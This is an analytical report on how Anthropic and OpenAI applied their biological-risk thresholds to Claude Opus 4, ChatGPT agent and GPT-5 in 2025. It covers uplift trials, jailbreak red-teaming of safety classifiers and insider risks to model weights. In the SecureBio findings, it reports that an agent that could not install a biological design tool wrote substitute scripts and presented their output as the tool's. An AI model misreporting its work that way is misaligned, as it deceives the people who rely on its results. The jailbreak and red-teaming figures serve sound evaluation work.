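# Do the biological-risk decisions of 2025 predict how Anthropic and OpenAI act at research-automation thresholds?

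## What did the 2025 safety policies promise to do when a model reached a dangerous ability?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have published policies committing them to stronger protections once a model has certain abilities they consider dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September of that year, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework. Each policy names a few of these abilities. The level of ability that triggers the commitment is usually called a capability threshold.

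Until the spring of 2025, neither company had reported a model that needed the stronger protections. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4 in May. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for a user, in July, and GPT-5 in August. Each company treated its models as possibly able to help someone make a biological weapon and released them with added safeguards.

The same policies also set thresholds for AI that takes over the work of AI research, and the biological decisions are the obvious precedent for how Anthropic and OpenAI will act at those thresholds. The strength of that precedent depends on what the companies had promised, and the promises gave them more discretion than the word "commitment" might suggest.

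### How a threshold policy works

The promises have the general form of an if-then commitment. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes this roughly as a commitment that if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to put them there.

In the primer's worked example, making a biological weapon takes expertise that few people have, and an AI model might supply it by advising a novice through each difficulty. A user could get that advice with a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the model's training to refuse. A thief could get it by copying the model weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, and removing its refusals. A developer therefore needs both deployment safeguards, which limit what users can get from the model, and security controls, which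 protect the weights from theft.

Next, the developer sets the threshold, a description of the ability that would make the threat real, and tests its models against it. Developers can't run the experiment that would settle the matter, which would recruit determined people with no expertise, give some of them the model, and see who managed to make and release a weapon. Laboratory studies with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen come closer, but they are slow and expensive. Developers mostly rely on quicker tests that are easier than the real task, such as questions about biology and laboratory work. A model that fails these tests would probably be little help to someone making a weapon, but passing them shows rather little, because a model that can answer the questions may still be unable to guide a novice through the laboratory work.

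At some point, tests can no longer rule out that a model is dangerous but do not yet prove that it is. Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent both reached this point, and the two companies' policies handled it differently.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective 14 May 2025, required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated. Anthropic then had to test the model without its safety training, allow for the tools a realistic attacker would have, forecast how much further the results might rise, and make an affirmative case that the model was still some way from the Capability Threshold. If it could not make that case, it promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic noted in a footnote that this might last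 for "a substantial period". This report uses "precautionary activation" to mean applying a threshold's protections on these grounds, without a finding that the ability is present. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) also describes the step taken for Claude Opus 4 as precautionary, although version 2.2 required that step of a developer unable to rule the threshold out.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version of 15 April 2025, did not require OpenAI to presume that a model had crossed a threshold when the evidence was unclear. Staff ran automated tests with warning scores set in advance, and could add "deep dives" such as expert probing or laboratory studies. An internal committee then judged from all the evidence whether the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI did promise to start work on safeguards once a model looked likely to cross, and to treat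 any single round of tests as a lower bound on ability. In July, OpenAI acknowledged in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the report on tests and risks released with the product, that it lacked "definitive evidence" but had applied the safeguards anyway, which the framework allowed but did not require.

### The biological thresholds

A model reached Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Anthropic judged this help against what the same people could do with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding, up to a year and no specialised expertise at the start.

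OpenAI called its equivalent the High level for biological and chemical capability. A model reached it if it could give "novice" actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enabled them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defined this assistance relative to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

At the lower threshold, both companies were guarding against similar attackers: amateurs, alone or in small groups, with some scientific training and no state backing. OpenAI described the danger as more frequent attacks by non-state actors using known agents. At the next level up, Anthropic's CBRN-4 concerned substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. OpenAI's Critical level concerned a model that could help experts develop a dangerous new agent, or complete the whole engineering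 cycle of a biological threat without human involvement. Following the same logic, Anthropic promised at the lower threshold to protect model weights from criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not from state programmes that specifically target the company or, after a change in the May version, from more sophisticated insiders.

OpenAI had moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of its main list of risks, partly because nobody can study nuclear weapons development properly outside classified settings, while Anthropic kept chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together.

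The loose wording matters more for judging conduct, because an outsider can hardly ever show that a company missed its threshold, and the company has wide latitude in deciding that it has met it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that nobody can tell whether High means enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The same complaint applies to Anthropic's phrase "significantly help". Anthropic admitted in footnotes that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold and that the comparison with 2023 was hard to make in practice. It kept a more specific list of worrying abilities but did not publish it. Its summary also defined the threshold as help to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, while its appendix defined it as help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one. Under the appendix wording, a model that greatly helped with a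 single stage would cross the threshold.

### The safeguard promise and the hold-back promise

A threshold policy commits a company to apply stronger safeguards when a model reaches the threshold, and to hold back if those safeguards are not ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the non-profit that introduced the responsible-scaling idea, lists the conditions for halting deployment separately from the safeguards. Governments had asked for the second commitment in blunt terms. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the agreed thresholds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

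Both companies' safeguard promises specified outcomes more than methods. Anthropic required the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. For deployment, this meant adversarial testing had to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to consistently extract information that greatly raised their ability to do catastrophic harm. Anthropic did not specify how many hours of testing were needed or what result counted as a pass. It measured the attackers' gain against "other available tools", with no fixed year, so the test gets easier to meet as rival models improve, even though the threshold itself stays anchored to 2023. OpenAI required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It could argue that the model resists misuse, that monitoring catches abusers in time,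 or that only trustworthy people have access. It listed supporting measures as examples and said it might not use them all.

The hold-back promise differed by activity, and the difference between stopping a release, stopping training and stopping use inside the company will matter later. At the biological threshold it came to this:

| | Anthropic, RSP 2.2 | OpenAI, High level |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards ready | May release the model and train further ones, after checking that the model needs no higher standard | May release the model |
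| Not ready: release | Interim measures that give equal assurance; failing those, withdraws the model | Holds the release |
| Not ready: training | Pauses training of equally or more capable models until ASL-3 security is in place | No pause; security controls must meet the High standard during development |
| Internal use | Access controls and monitoring replace the full public standard | No biological misuse safeguards required before external release |

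OpenAI promised to halt development only if a model reached the Critical level, and only until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic reserved its strongest measures, withdrawing a released model or deleting its weights, for an "unlikely event", and expected interim protections to make them rare. These protections might include blocking the model's answers in a sensitive field or switching to a weaker model for that field alone.

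Both companies' policies therefore prescribed the same response to a model over the threshold, which was to release it with adequate safeguards. Anthropic wrote that once it had met the ASL-3 safeguards and checked that the next level was unnecessary, "we may proceed with deploying and training models above the Capability Threshold". OpenAI's committee could recommend deployment if it was confident in the safeguards. Similarly, under OpenAI's earlier framework, as the Carnegie Endowment described it, a model could be released once its score after mitigation was "medium" or lower. In the 2025 revision OpenAI added that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". So neither company breached its policy merely by not pausing in 2025. A breach would have been releasing a model before the safeguards met the standard or, at Anthropic, continuing to train comparable models without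 the security half of ASL-3.

This limits what we can learn from the three launches. The companies applied the promised safeguards, but the promise to hold back a model constrains a company only when its safeguards are late. A company can avoid that situation by preparing early. The Carnegie Endowment claims this as one of the main benefits of such commitments, because developers know from them what to build and by when. A company can also avoid it by judging its own safeguards generously, and outsiders can't tell on launch day which of the two happened.

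### Who decided, and who checked

At Anthropic, the decision was made by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for ensuring that the company carries out the policy. Staff wrote a Capability Report on what the model could do and, where the higher standard applied, a Safeguards Report on how the company had met it. The two officers ruled on both reports. Before moving forward, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Under version 2.2, the board had to approve changes to the policy, but neither the board nor the Trust had a vote on a launch.

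OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the reports on capability and safeguards and made a recommendation. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the group as a team of internal safety leaders. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, then decided, and could accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appointed the group's members and chair for one-year terms, and could decide without the group, which under the framework had no ability to "filibuster". But the board's Safety and Security Committee could review a decision, and the board could reverse it. Anthropic's launch procedure did not include a board power to reverse decisions.

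Outside checks were weaker. Anthropic promised to commission a third-party review about once a year of whether it had followed the procedure, not whether the outcome was right. It also promised to notify a United States government body when a model needed more than its baseline protections. OpenAI offered independent testing when it thought a launch warranted it and "when available and feasible". Both let employees report suspected breaches, and Anthropic let them do so anonymously. Both said they would publish their findings with major releases, with sensitive details removed. If Anthropic trained or used a model without releasing it publicly, it expected to give the evaluation details to the government instead, so the public record of its decisions depends largely on public releases.

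Both policies were voluntary, and no outsider could stop a release under either. Each company also said it might relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without comparable ones. OpenAI said that in doing so it would rigorously confirm the facts, say publicly what it was doing, avoid any meaningful increase in overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's conditions, in a footnote, were looser. It might lower the required safeguards because its own addition to the risk would be small, and would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

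The companies could also rewrite their policies between models. In March 2025, two months before Claude Opus 4, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below, saying that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced version 2.2 entirely.

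## What did Anthropic do when it could not rule out the biological threshold for Claude Opus 4?

Anthropic began preparing for this decision one model earlier. When it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it judged the model far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to release under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), the baseline protections that had covered every Claude model until then. But the model did better than earlier models on tasks that stand in for weapons work, and people who used it in trials did somewhat better than people who did not. Anthropic expected a model in the near future to be close to or over the threshold.

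After that launch, Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next top model whether or not tests showed a need for them. It explained in its activation report that it wanted the protections ready before the policy required them, and that it expected to get some of them wrong at first and wanted to start correcting them early.

The RSP did not require Anthropic to build ASL-3 protections for a model it had not yet tested, so its preparation was voluntary. The protections became mandatory when its testers could not show that Claude Opus 4 was safely below the threshold.

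### The tests

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities, tested Opus 4 alongside a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. The team tested versions saved at several points in training, some with the safety training removed so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. Because different versions did well in different subjects, the team reported the best score any version reached. A second internal group, Alignment Stress Testing, critiqued the findings before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ruled on them.

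The most direct evidence came from a controlled trial described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models. The trial measured uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model than with other available tools. Anthropic hired outside participants through two contracting firms and gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

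The control group averaged 25%, participants with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and participants with Opus 4 averaged 63%, each with a margin of 11 to 13 points. Anthropic calculated the uplift as 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. In the previous round, the uplift for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 1.53 times after Deloitte updated the rubric. Every participant made at least one critical error.

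Anthropic's threat analysis had put acceptable risk at an uplift of 2.8 times or less, and significant additional risk at 5 times or more. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, which was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided that the result was "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the threshold. A company that wanted to use the less demanding standard could have called this a pass, so the decision is the best evidence in the episode that Anthropic was being careful.

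The trial could not have supported much confidence in either direction, though. The groups were so small and the margins so wide that the true figure could easily lie above 2.8. The trial also could not have shown that the model was over the upper line, because when the control group scores 25%, even perfect scores in the other group amount to an uplift of only four times.

Still, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven developers, lists a trial of this kind only for Anthropic. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, recorded none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI.

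The other tests were cheaper and less like the real task:

| Test | Line Anthropic used | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | 2.8 times or less is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the threshold out; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
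| Laboratory biology questions | Human level on all four parts | Three of four | Approaching it on three |

The virology scores count success within five attempts, so they are higher than single-attempt scores would be. Opus 4's result on the first task still passed the score Anthropic had set for ruling the threshold in. But both new models did slightly worse on the knowledge questions than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had scored 18. Anthropic thought the human grading of those questions was unreliable. A separate multiple-choice virology test was no longer useful because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the expert average of 22.1%.

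Anthropic also relied on red-teamers, people who probe a model for ways to misuse it. Biosecurity specialists at Deloitte spent three days questioning the models. Anthropic set no passing score, but asked them whether releasing each model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully raise the risk. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the route to a weapon, while Sonnet 4 had improved in places but not enough to increase harm. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside partners told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested.

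Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, was blunter when he told *TIME* that a user could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that the company's modelling suggested "this might be possible", according to Garrison Lovely's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025).

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. It called the Opus 4 decision precautionary and provisional, and said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

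Anthropic had thinner evidence for its Sonnet 4 decision. RSP version 2.2 required an affirmative case that a model was well short of the threshold. Sonnet 4 scored above 50% on both virology tasks, and only scores below that line would have ruled the threshold out. Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation when scores fell between 50% and 80%, as these did, but Anthropic compared them only with the 80% line and noted that Sonnet 4 was under it. Its trial participants had also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was "likely less capable" than the one it released. Anthropic planned more testing and did not expect the answer to change. The decision may well have been right, since the Deloitte specialists found Sonnet 4 close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly behind Opus 4, but Anthropic gave Sonnet 4 a benefit of the doubt that it did not give Opus 4.

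Before it could release Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic also had to show that the model did not need ASL-4, the next standard up. One expert in bioengineering and biosecurity tested it for two days and thought it unlikely to help experts to a seriously worrying degree. On questions about unusual biological engineering, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 against 0.41 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic treated this comparison as weak evidence, partly because comparing each model only with the last one can hide a gradual approach to a threshold. All the models fell clearly short on four of six computational biology tasks, and Anthropic found that some answers had leaked into the published literature or the models' training data.

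Anthropic acknowledged that it is uncertain how these results translate into real attacks. It did not know how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge, and its estimates of real-world uplift came from a probabilistic model. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) start from the Opus 4 decision and ask whether such tests measure the danger at all. Testing was also uneven across types of risk. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on government institutes in Britain and the United States. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested the models for nuclear and radiological risks, and Anthropic does not publish those results.

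### Screening what users ask and what the model answers

After consulting experts, Anthropic expected that an amateur would need dozens of exchanges with a model over weeks or months to make a weapon. It therefore concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections across a whole subject. It did not try to stop users from learning single facts that anyone can look up.

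The main defence was a set of classifiers, smaller language models that check the user's messages and Claude's answers and block the exchange if it falls within a narrow range of harmful material. To train them, Anthropic first described prohibited uses, permissible uses close to the dangerous ones, and clearly harmless uses. It then had a model generate examples of each kind and trained the classifiers to tell them apart.

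Sharma and colleagues (2025) described the method in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They invited 405 people to attack an early version, and in more than 3,000 estimated hours nobody found a universal jailbreak that drew out as much detail as an unguarded model would give on most of the questions. That version refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so they built a lighter one. In automated tests, the lighter version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The result from the human attackers therefore applies to the early version, not the lighter one.

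Anthropic then opened a public challenge. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, and four of them got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. The four people's jailbreaks usually drew out less detail than a model without safeguards would have given. Anthropic called this gap consistent, but its figures show that the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher on one of the eight questions.

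This is only indirect evidence about the safeguards Anthropic released with Opus 4. The public challenge used questions about chemical weapons, while the classifiers at launch covered only biological ones. The launch classifiers were also smaller than those tested in the challenge, and Anthropic had tuned them to raise fewer false alarms. Anthropic acknowledged that the released system might therefore be less robust than the challenge results suggested.

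Anthropic tested the launch classifiers directly. They blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts built by applying known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions, although the answers came from an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also blocked 98.3% of jailbreaks that people had devised against an early system, while the version that had withstood thousands of hours of attack blocked 93.1%. They blocked all the material from an internal uplift trial. When Anthropic reran the biology prompts from its routine safety tests on Opus 4 with the classifiers on, the classifiers caught every harmful answer.

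Other measures covered what the classifiers missed:

- Slower and more powerful classifiers reviewed conversations afterwards. They could not stop an answer, but they could reveal a jailbreak that someone had already used.
- A bug bounty paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic worked out that the top payment came to $520 an hour for someone who took 50 hours. Before launch, the participants attacked classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the programme then moved to Opus 4.
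- Outside firms watched public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and for stolen access keys.
- Organisations with a legitimate need, once staff had checked them by hand, could use the model without the real-time blocks. Anthropic kept monitoring them and could restore the blocks.

When it learned of a jailbreak, Anthropic planned to have a language model write many variations on it, then train a new classifier on those variations. In a test on older attack data, this cut the attack success rate from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took under an hour, but deploying it could take days. The method also led to more refusals of legitimate questions. On a set of graduate-level biology questions, false alarms rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

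The ASL-3 Deployment Standard required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, but left Anthropic to decide what that meant. Anthropic interpreted it as putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and conceded that a stricter reading was possible. The policy was also loose about the baseline for measuring added harm, and there Anthropic chose the stricter comparison, the tools of 2023. It expected an effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on no more than 10 to 20% of days. Readers may disagree about whether that counts as robust, but Anthropic did publish a figure, and later events tested it.

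### Protecting the model weights

The second half of ASL-3 is meant to prevent theft of the model weights, and Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for this purpose. Most were standard practice at companies that take security seriously, such as allowing only approved software to run on staff computers and requiring extra review of changes to sensitive code.

Two controls directly protect the weights. Employees who need access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their permission expires. Anthropic also began to limit how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because a large model's weights take up a lot of space, a low enough limit would make copying them slow and give security staff time to notice. The company described these limits as preliminary and expected them to become tight enough only over time.

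Under ASL-3, Anthropic also expected 5% to 10% of its employees to work on security. It reported 5.2%, including "security-adjacent" roles. Anthropic said it still needed to reduce the exceptions to its controls and the ways around them, so some of the 100 controls had gaps on launch day. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements.

### A footnote changed eight days before launch

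Version 2.2 of the RSP took effect on 14 May 2025, and Opus 4 launched on 22 May. The new version changed a footnote listing the people ASL-3 security did not have to stop. Anthropic announced no changes to its models or tests between those dates.

Anthropic calls this a "minor revision" in its history of the policy. Previously, the only employees the policy explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled staff working for a foreign government. The new footnote excluded insiders who were either sophisticated or state-compromised.

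Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access, regardless of skill. A basic insider has no permanent or temporary access to systems that process model weights, while a sophisticated insider has such access or can request it for a limited time. The standard therefore does not cover theft by an ordinary engineer with this access. Anthropic did not publish how many employees count as sophisticated insiders, but the share could be large because its staff build and run these models.

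Critics first objected to the timing. They asked why Anthropic would change the wording a week before the standard applied if its security already met the old wording. They suspected that it fell short, and that Anthropic might have been in breach from the day it found it could not rule out the threshold until the day the footnote changed. They had no proof, and innocent explanations are possible. Anthropic may have protected the weights with temporary measures, which the policy permitted, or a late review may have exposed a weakness. Anthropic's activation report does not date the finding that triggered ASL-3, so outsiders can't reconstruct the sequence.

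The critics also argued that the exclusion weakens protection against groups that remain covered. A criminal gang that breaks into an engineer's account gets the engineer's access, so protections that assume the engineer is honest do less to stop it.

According to those critics, Anthropic reasoned that stolen weights account for little of the danger from amateurs making biological weapons. This is plausible when an amateur would have to steal the weights personally, since looking for a jailbreak would be easier. It is less convincing once someone else has stolen the model and posted it online, where any amateur could use it. In its own case for its deployment safeguards, Anthropic relied on ASL-3 security to make both kinds of theft unlikely.

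Anthropic's two-person rule applies to the employees whom the footnote excluded, and the company named better protection against sophisticated insiders as future work, so the practical change in security may have been small. The change in what Anthropic promised was larger and extended beyond biology. Under version 2.2, the first research-automation threshold required the same ASL-3 Security Standard, so the looser footnote applied there too. Anthropic reportedly answered that the dangers at that threshold do not depend on theft either.

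### The charge of backpedalling

Lovely, a freelance journalist, raised a different complaint on launch day. Anthropic had promised in 2023 that by the time it reached ASL-3, it would define ASL-4, including the tests that would give warning of it. It had since dropped that promise and was now treating a model as ASL-3 without having published the tests.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated. The spokesperson said that since a revision in October 2024, the levels had referred to sets of safeguards, and the company no longer had to define each future level in advance. Anthropic later added, correctly, that its current policy stated which abilities would call for ASL-4. The company tested Opus 4 against the biological threshold before release. Lovely accepted the point about the thresholds but replied that the original promise had also covered the warning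 tests.

The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could rewrite its promises at will, saying that the board must approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Lovely pointed out that a promise about the Trust had itself gone unmet. *TIME* had reported that the Trust would appoint three of the company's five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 Anthropic's website listed only four directors in all. Even so, he thought Anthropic was keeping most of its commitments and taking substantial precautions that it was not sure it needed.

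The complaint about the missing tests is factually correct, but the omission probably did not change the Opus 4 decision. Anthropic did look for ASL-4 abilities, and everything it found suggested the model was well short of them. The footnote is more troubling, because Anthropic relaxed a requirement just before having to meet it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similarly mixed verdict in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He credited the company with successfully putting the ASL-3 safeguards in place, but wrote that requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

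### Did the launch wait for the safeguards?

Nothing Anthropic published at the time shows that it postponed the release of Claude Opus 4 or paused its training or internal use. In the activation report, the company described starting work on protections after Claude 3.7 Sonnet so that they would be ready by the time a model needed them. If that worked as intended, Anthropic had no need to delay.

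Anthropic could have delayed Opus 4 without anyone outside the company knowing. It had to approve a report on its safeguards before release, and it could have held the model back for days or weeks while staff finished the classifiers. It would have had a reason to disclose a delay for safety, which would have been good evidence that the policy worked. But Anthropic had announced no launch date for Opus 4, so outsiders would not have seen it miss one.

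The RSP's effect on training is harder to assess. It barred Anthropic from training comparable models until ASL-3 security was in place, which could have set the company back far more than a late launch by stopping work on the next model. Anthropic tested versions of Opus 4 throughout training, so it may have seen the worrying results well before May, while it was still completing the security controls. Only Anthropic's internal records could show whether the rule ever stopped a training run, and whether the change of footnote helped to avoid that.

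In its 2026 *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic wrote that the policy had pushed it to develop more accurate classifiers during this period and that the ASL-3 standard "did prove feasible", but neither claim involves a model that it held back.

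## What did OpenAI do with ChatGPT agent and GPT-5?

OpenAI had warned the public that it would soon face the same decision as Anthropic. On 18 June 2025, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), it said it was adding safeguards as its models improved in biology and would host a biodefence summit in July. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, expected some successors of o3, a model released in April that reasons at length before it answers, to reach the High level, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk that AI could aid in biological* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that the company wanted "near perfection" from its safeguards, with human reviewers acting quickly on whatever automated detection missed.

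On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. On 7 August, it did the same with gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 family. Both times, it acknowledged it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold.

### Why OpenAI treated the two models as High

OpenAI argued that its earlier models were already on the cusp of the High threshold and that ChatGPT agent was slightly more capable. Each recent gain looked minor, but OpenAI believed that a series of minor gains could push a model over the threshold. Anthropic had seen the same danger in comparing each of its models only with the previous one.

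This is a sensible way to deal with gradual progress, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI classified the agent, and not o3, as High. OpenAI published experts' scores alongside its models' scores, but not which results would have led it to call the agent High. Anthropic had published its 2.8-times line, so readers could see that Opus 4 fell just short of it.

OpenAI gave a different reason for treating GPT-5 as High. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company judged that the model was still on the cusp of the threshold, and said it was treating the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates that might be more capable. It did not claim that GPT-5 was closer to the threshold than ChatGPT agent had been. OpenAI later treated GPT-5.5 and the model described in its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* as High too, so the precaution became routine.

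### What the tests found

OpenAI ran its main tests on "helpful-only" versions of the models, which it had trained not to refuse.

| Test | Human comparison | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 thinking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on the five stages of making a weapon | None published | Above 20% at every stage | Could assemble information at every stage |
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | Average of 40%; median expert 22.1% on a harder version used for GPT-5 | Above the average, no better than earlier models | Above the median expert |
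| Finding faults in published laboratory protocols, 108 questions | Median expert 42% | Best of the models, but below the median expert | Below the agent |
| Knowledge that comes from hands-on work | 80th-percentile expert 63%; expert consensus 80% | Between the two | Between the two, and below o3 |
| Finding faults in unpublished protocols, 52 protocols | 80th-percentile expert 36.4% | Test not yet in use | One point above o3 |

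These scores alone were weak evidence for a new category, because o3 did about as well. The better evidence came from outside specialists who spent time using the agent.

Eight staff members of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found the agent roughly level with o3, except that it did better on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. SecureBio thought this ability would be particularly useful to a malicious user. On ten questions that required a thorough literature search, the agent got four right, against an average of 1.5 for o3. But SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so almost any other capable model would have looked better. Its other findings were mixed. The product appeared to change during testing, and the agent began answering after one short step of reasoning and scored below o3 on two sets of questions. On another task, the agent could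 not install a biological design tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's.

OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only agent. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and scientists from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. The High threshold concerns novices, though, and the experts were more doubtful that the agent would help them as much. An undergraduate would still need practical skill and judgement, and the agent made errors that could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person. The experts did worry about a resourceful novice who persisted.

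GPT-5 gave OpenAI even less reason to reclassify. SecureBio found it broadly similar to o3, slightly weaker on some tests and slightly stronger on others. On a virology test that SecureBio designed to be hard for specialists, OpenAI reported 41.4% for GPT-5, 42.0% for o3 and 22.6% for human experts answering questions in their own fields. One result suggests the tests may have understated GPT-5's ability. The helpful-only version, meant to show the model's full ability, scored 42.9% on questions about dangerous human pathogens, while an ordinary version from two weeks earlier scored 53.7%.

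OpenAI could have used these results to argue that GPT-5 was no more dangerous than o3, which it had never treated as High. It chose the stricter category, as Anthropic had. But by August this required little extra work, because OpenAI had already built the safeguards for ChatGPT agent.

### The study of novices

OpenAI gave novices a pre-release version of the agent product to see whether they could get dangerous help from it, and counted the study among its tests of the safeguards. In its uplift trial, Anthropic had instead given people a model without safeguards to see how dangerous the model was.

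Experienced red-teamers without biosafety backgrounds first tried out the method. A vendor then recruited contractors with non-biology STEM backgrounds. After at least a day getting used to the agent, each person took two one-hour quizzes about making a biological weapon, one on abrin, a plant toxin, and one on anthrax. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions. Participants had the agent for one quiz, and search engines but no language model for the other. Graders gave partial credit for specific and complete answers.

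On the abrin quiz, the 38 people without the agent averaged 44.7% and the 48 people with it averaged 50.5%. On the anthrax quiz, the 48 people without it averaged 37.8% and the 33 people with it averaged 36.9%. The margins of error ranged from 4.3 to 9.7 points.

OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect, which it set at 0.6 standard deviations. Its one-sided test of whether the agent's effect was larger than that gave p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. Testing the same data for an effect smaller than 0.6 would give p-values of roughly 0.05 and 0.01. That is reasonable evidence against a large effect in this setting, though it is borderline for abrin. A non-significant result usually shows only that a study failed to find something, perhaps because it was too small.

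The study doesn't rule out a moderate effect. On the abrin quiz, the two groups' margins of error allow a true gap of about 15 points, which would raise the average score by a third. The study also can't show that the underlying model was below the High threshold, because participants used the product rather than the helpful-only version.

A bigger problem is that each quiz lasted only an hour, too short to measure the effect of prolonged use. OpenAI's own analysis was that an attacker would need to use the model for weeks or months, and the experts had worried about novices who persist. OpenAI nevertheless cited the study as its reason for thinking there was little risk of users piecing together dangerous information over many sessions. It made the same argument for GPT-5, although the people in the study had used the agent.

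### The safeguards, layer by layer

OpenAI planned for attacks by the novices described in its High threshold and by experts whom the model might help make or modify a known biological agent. The threshold did not cover experts, so OpenAI went further than its framework required. It also sorted biological content into three groups: help with weapons that has almost no legitimate use, detailed help with work that could serve either medicine or weapons, and general explanation.

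OpenAI began by training the agent to refuse all requests in the first group and never to give detailed, usable help in the second. On difficult prompts written by red-teamers with relevant PhDs, the agent responded safely 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI did not treat as High. On a filtered sample resembling the riskiest real traffic, the agent's rate was 96.9%.

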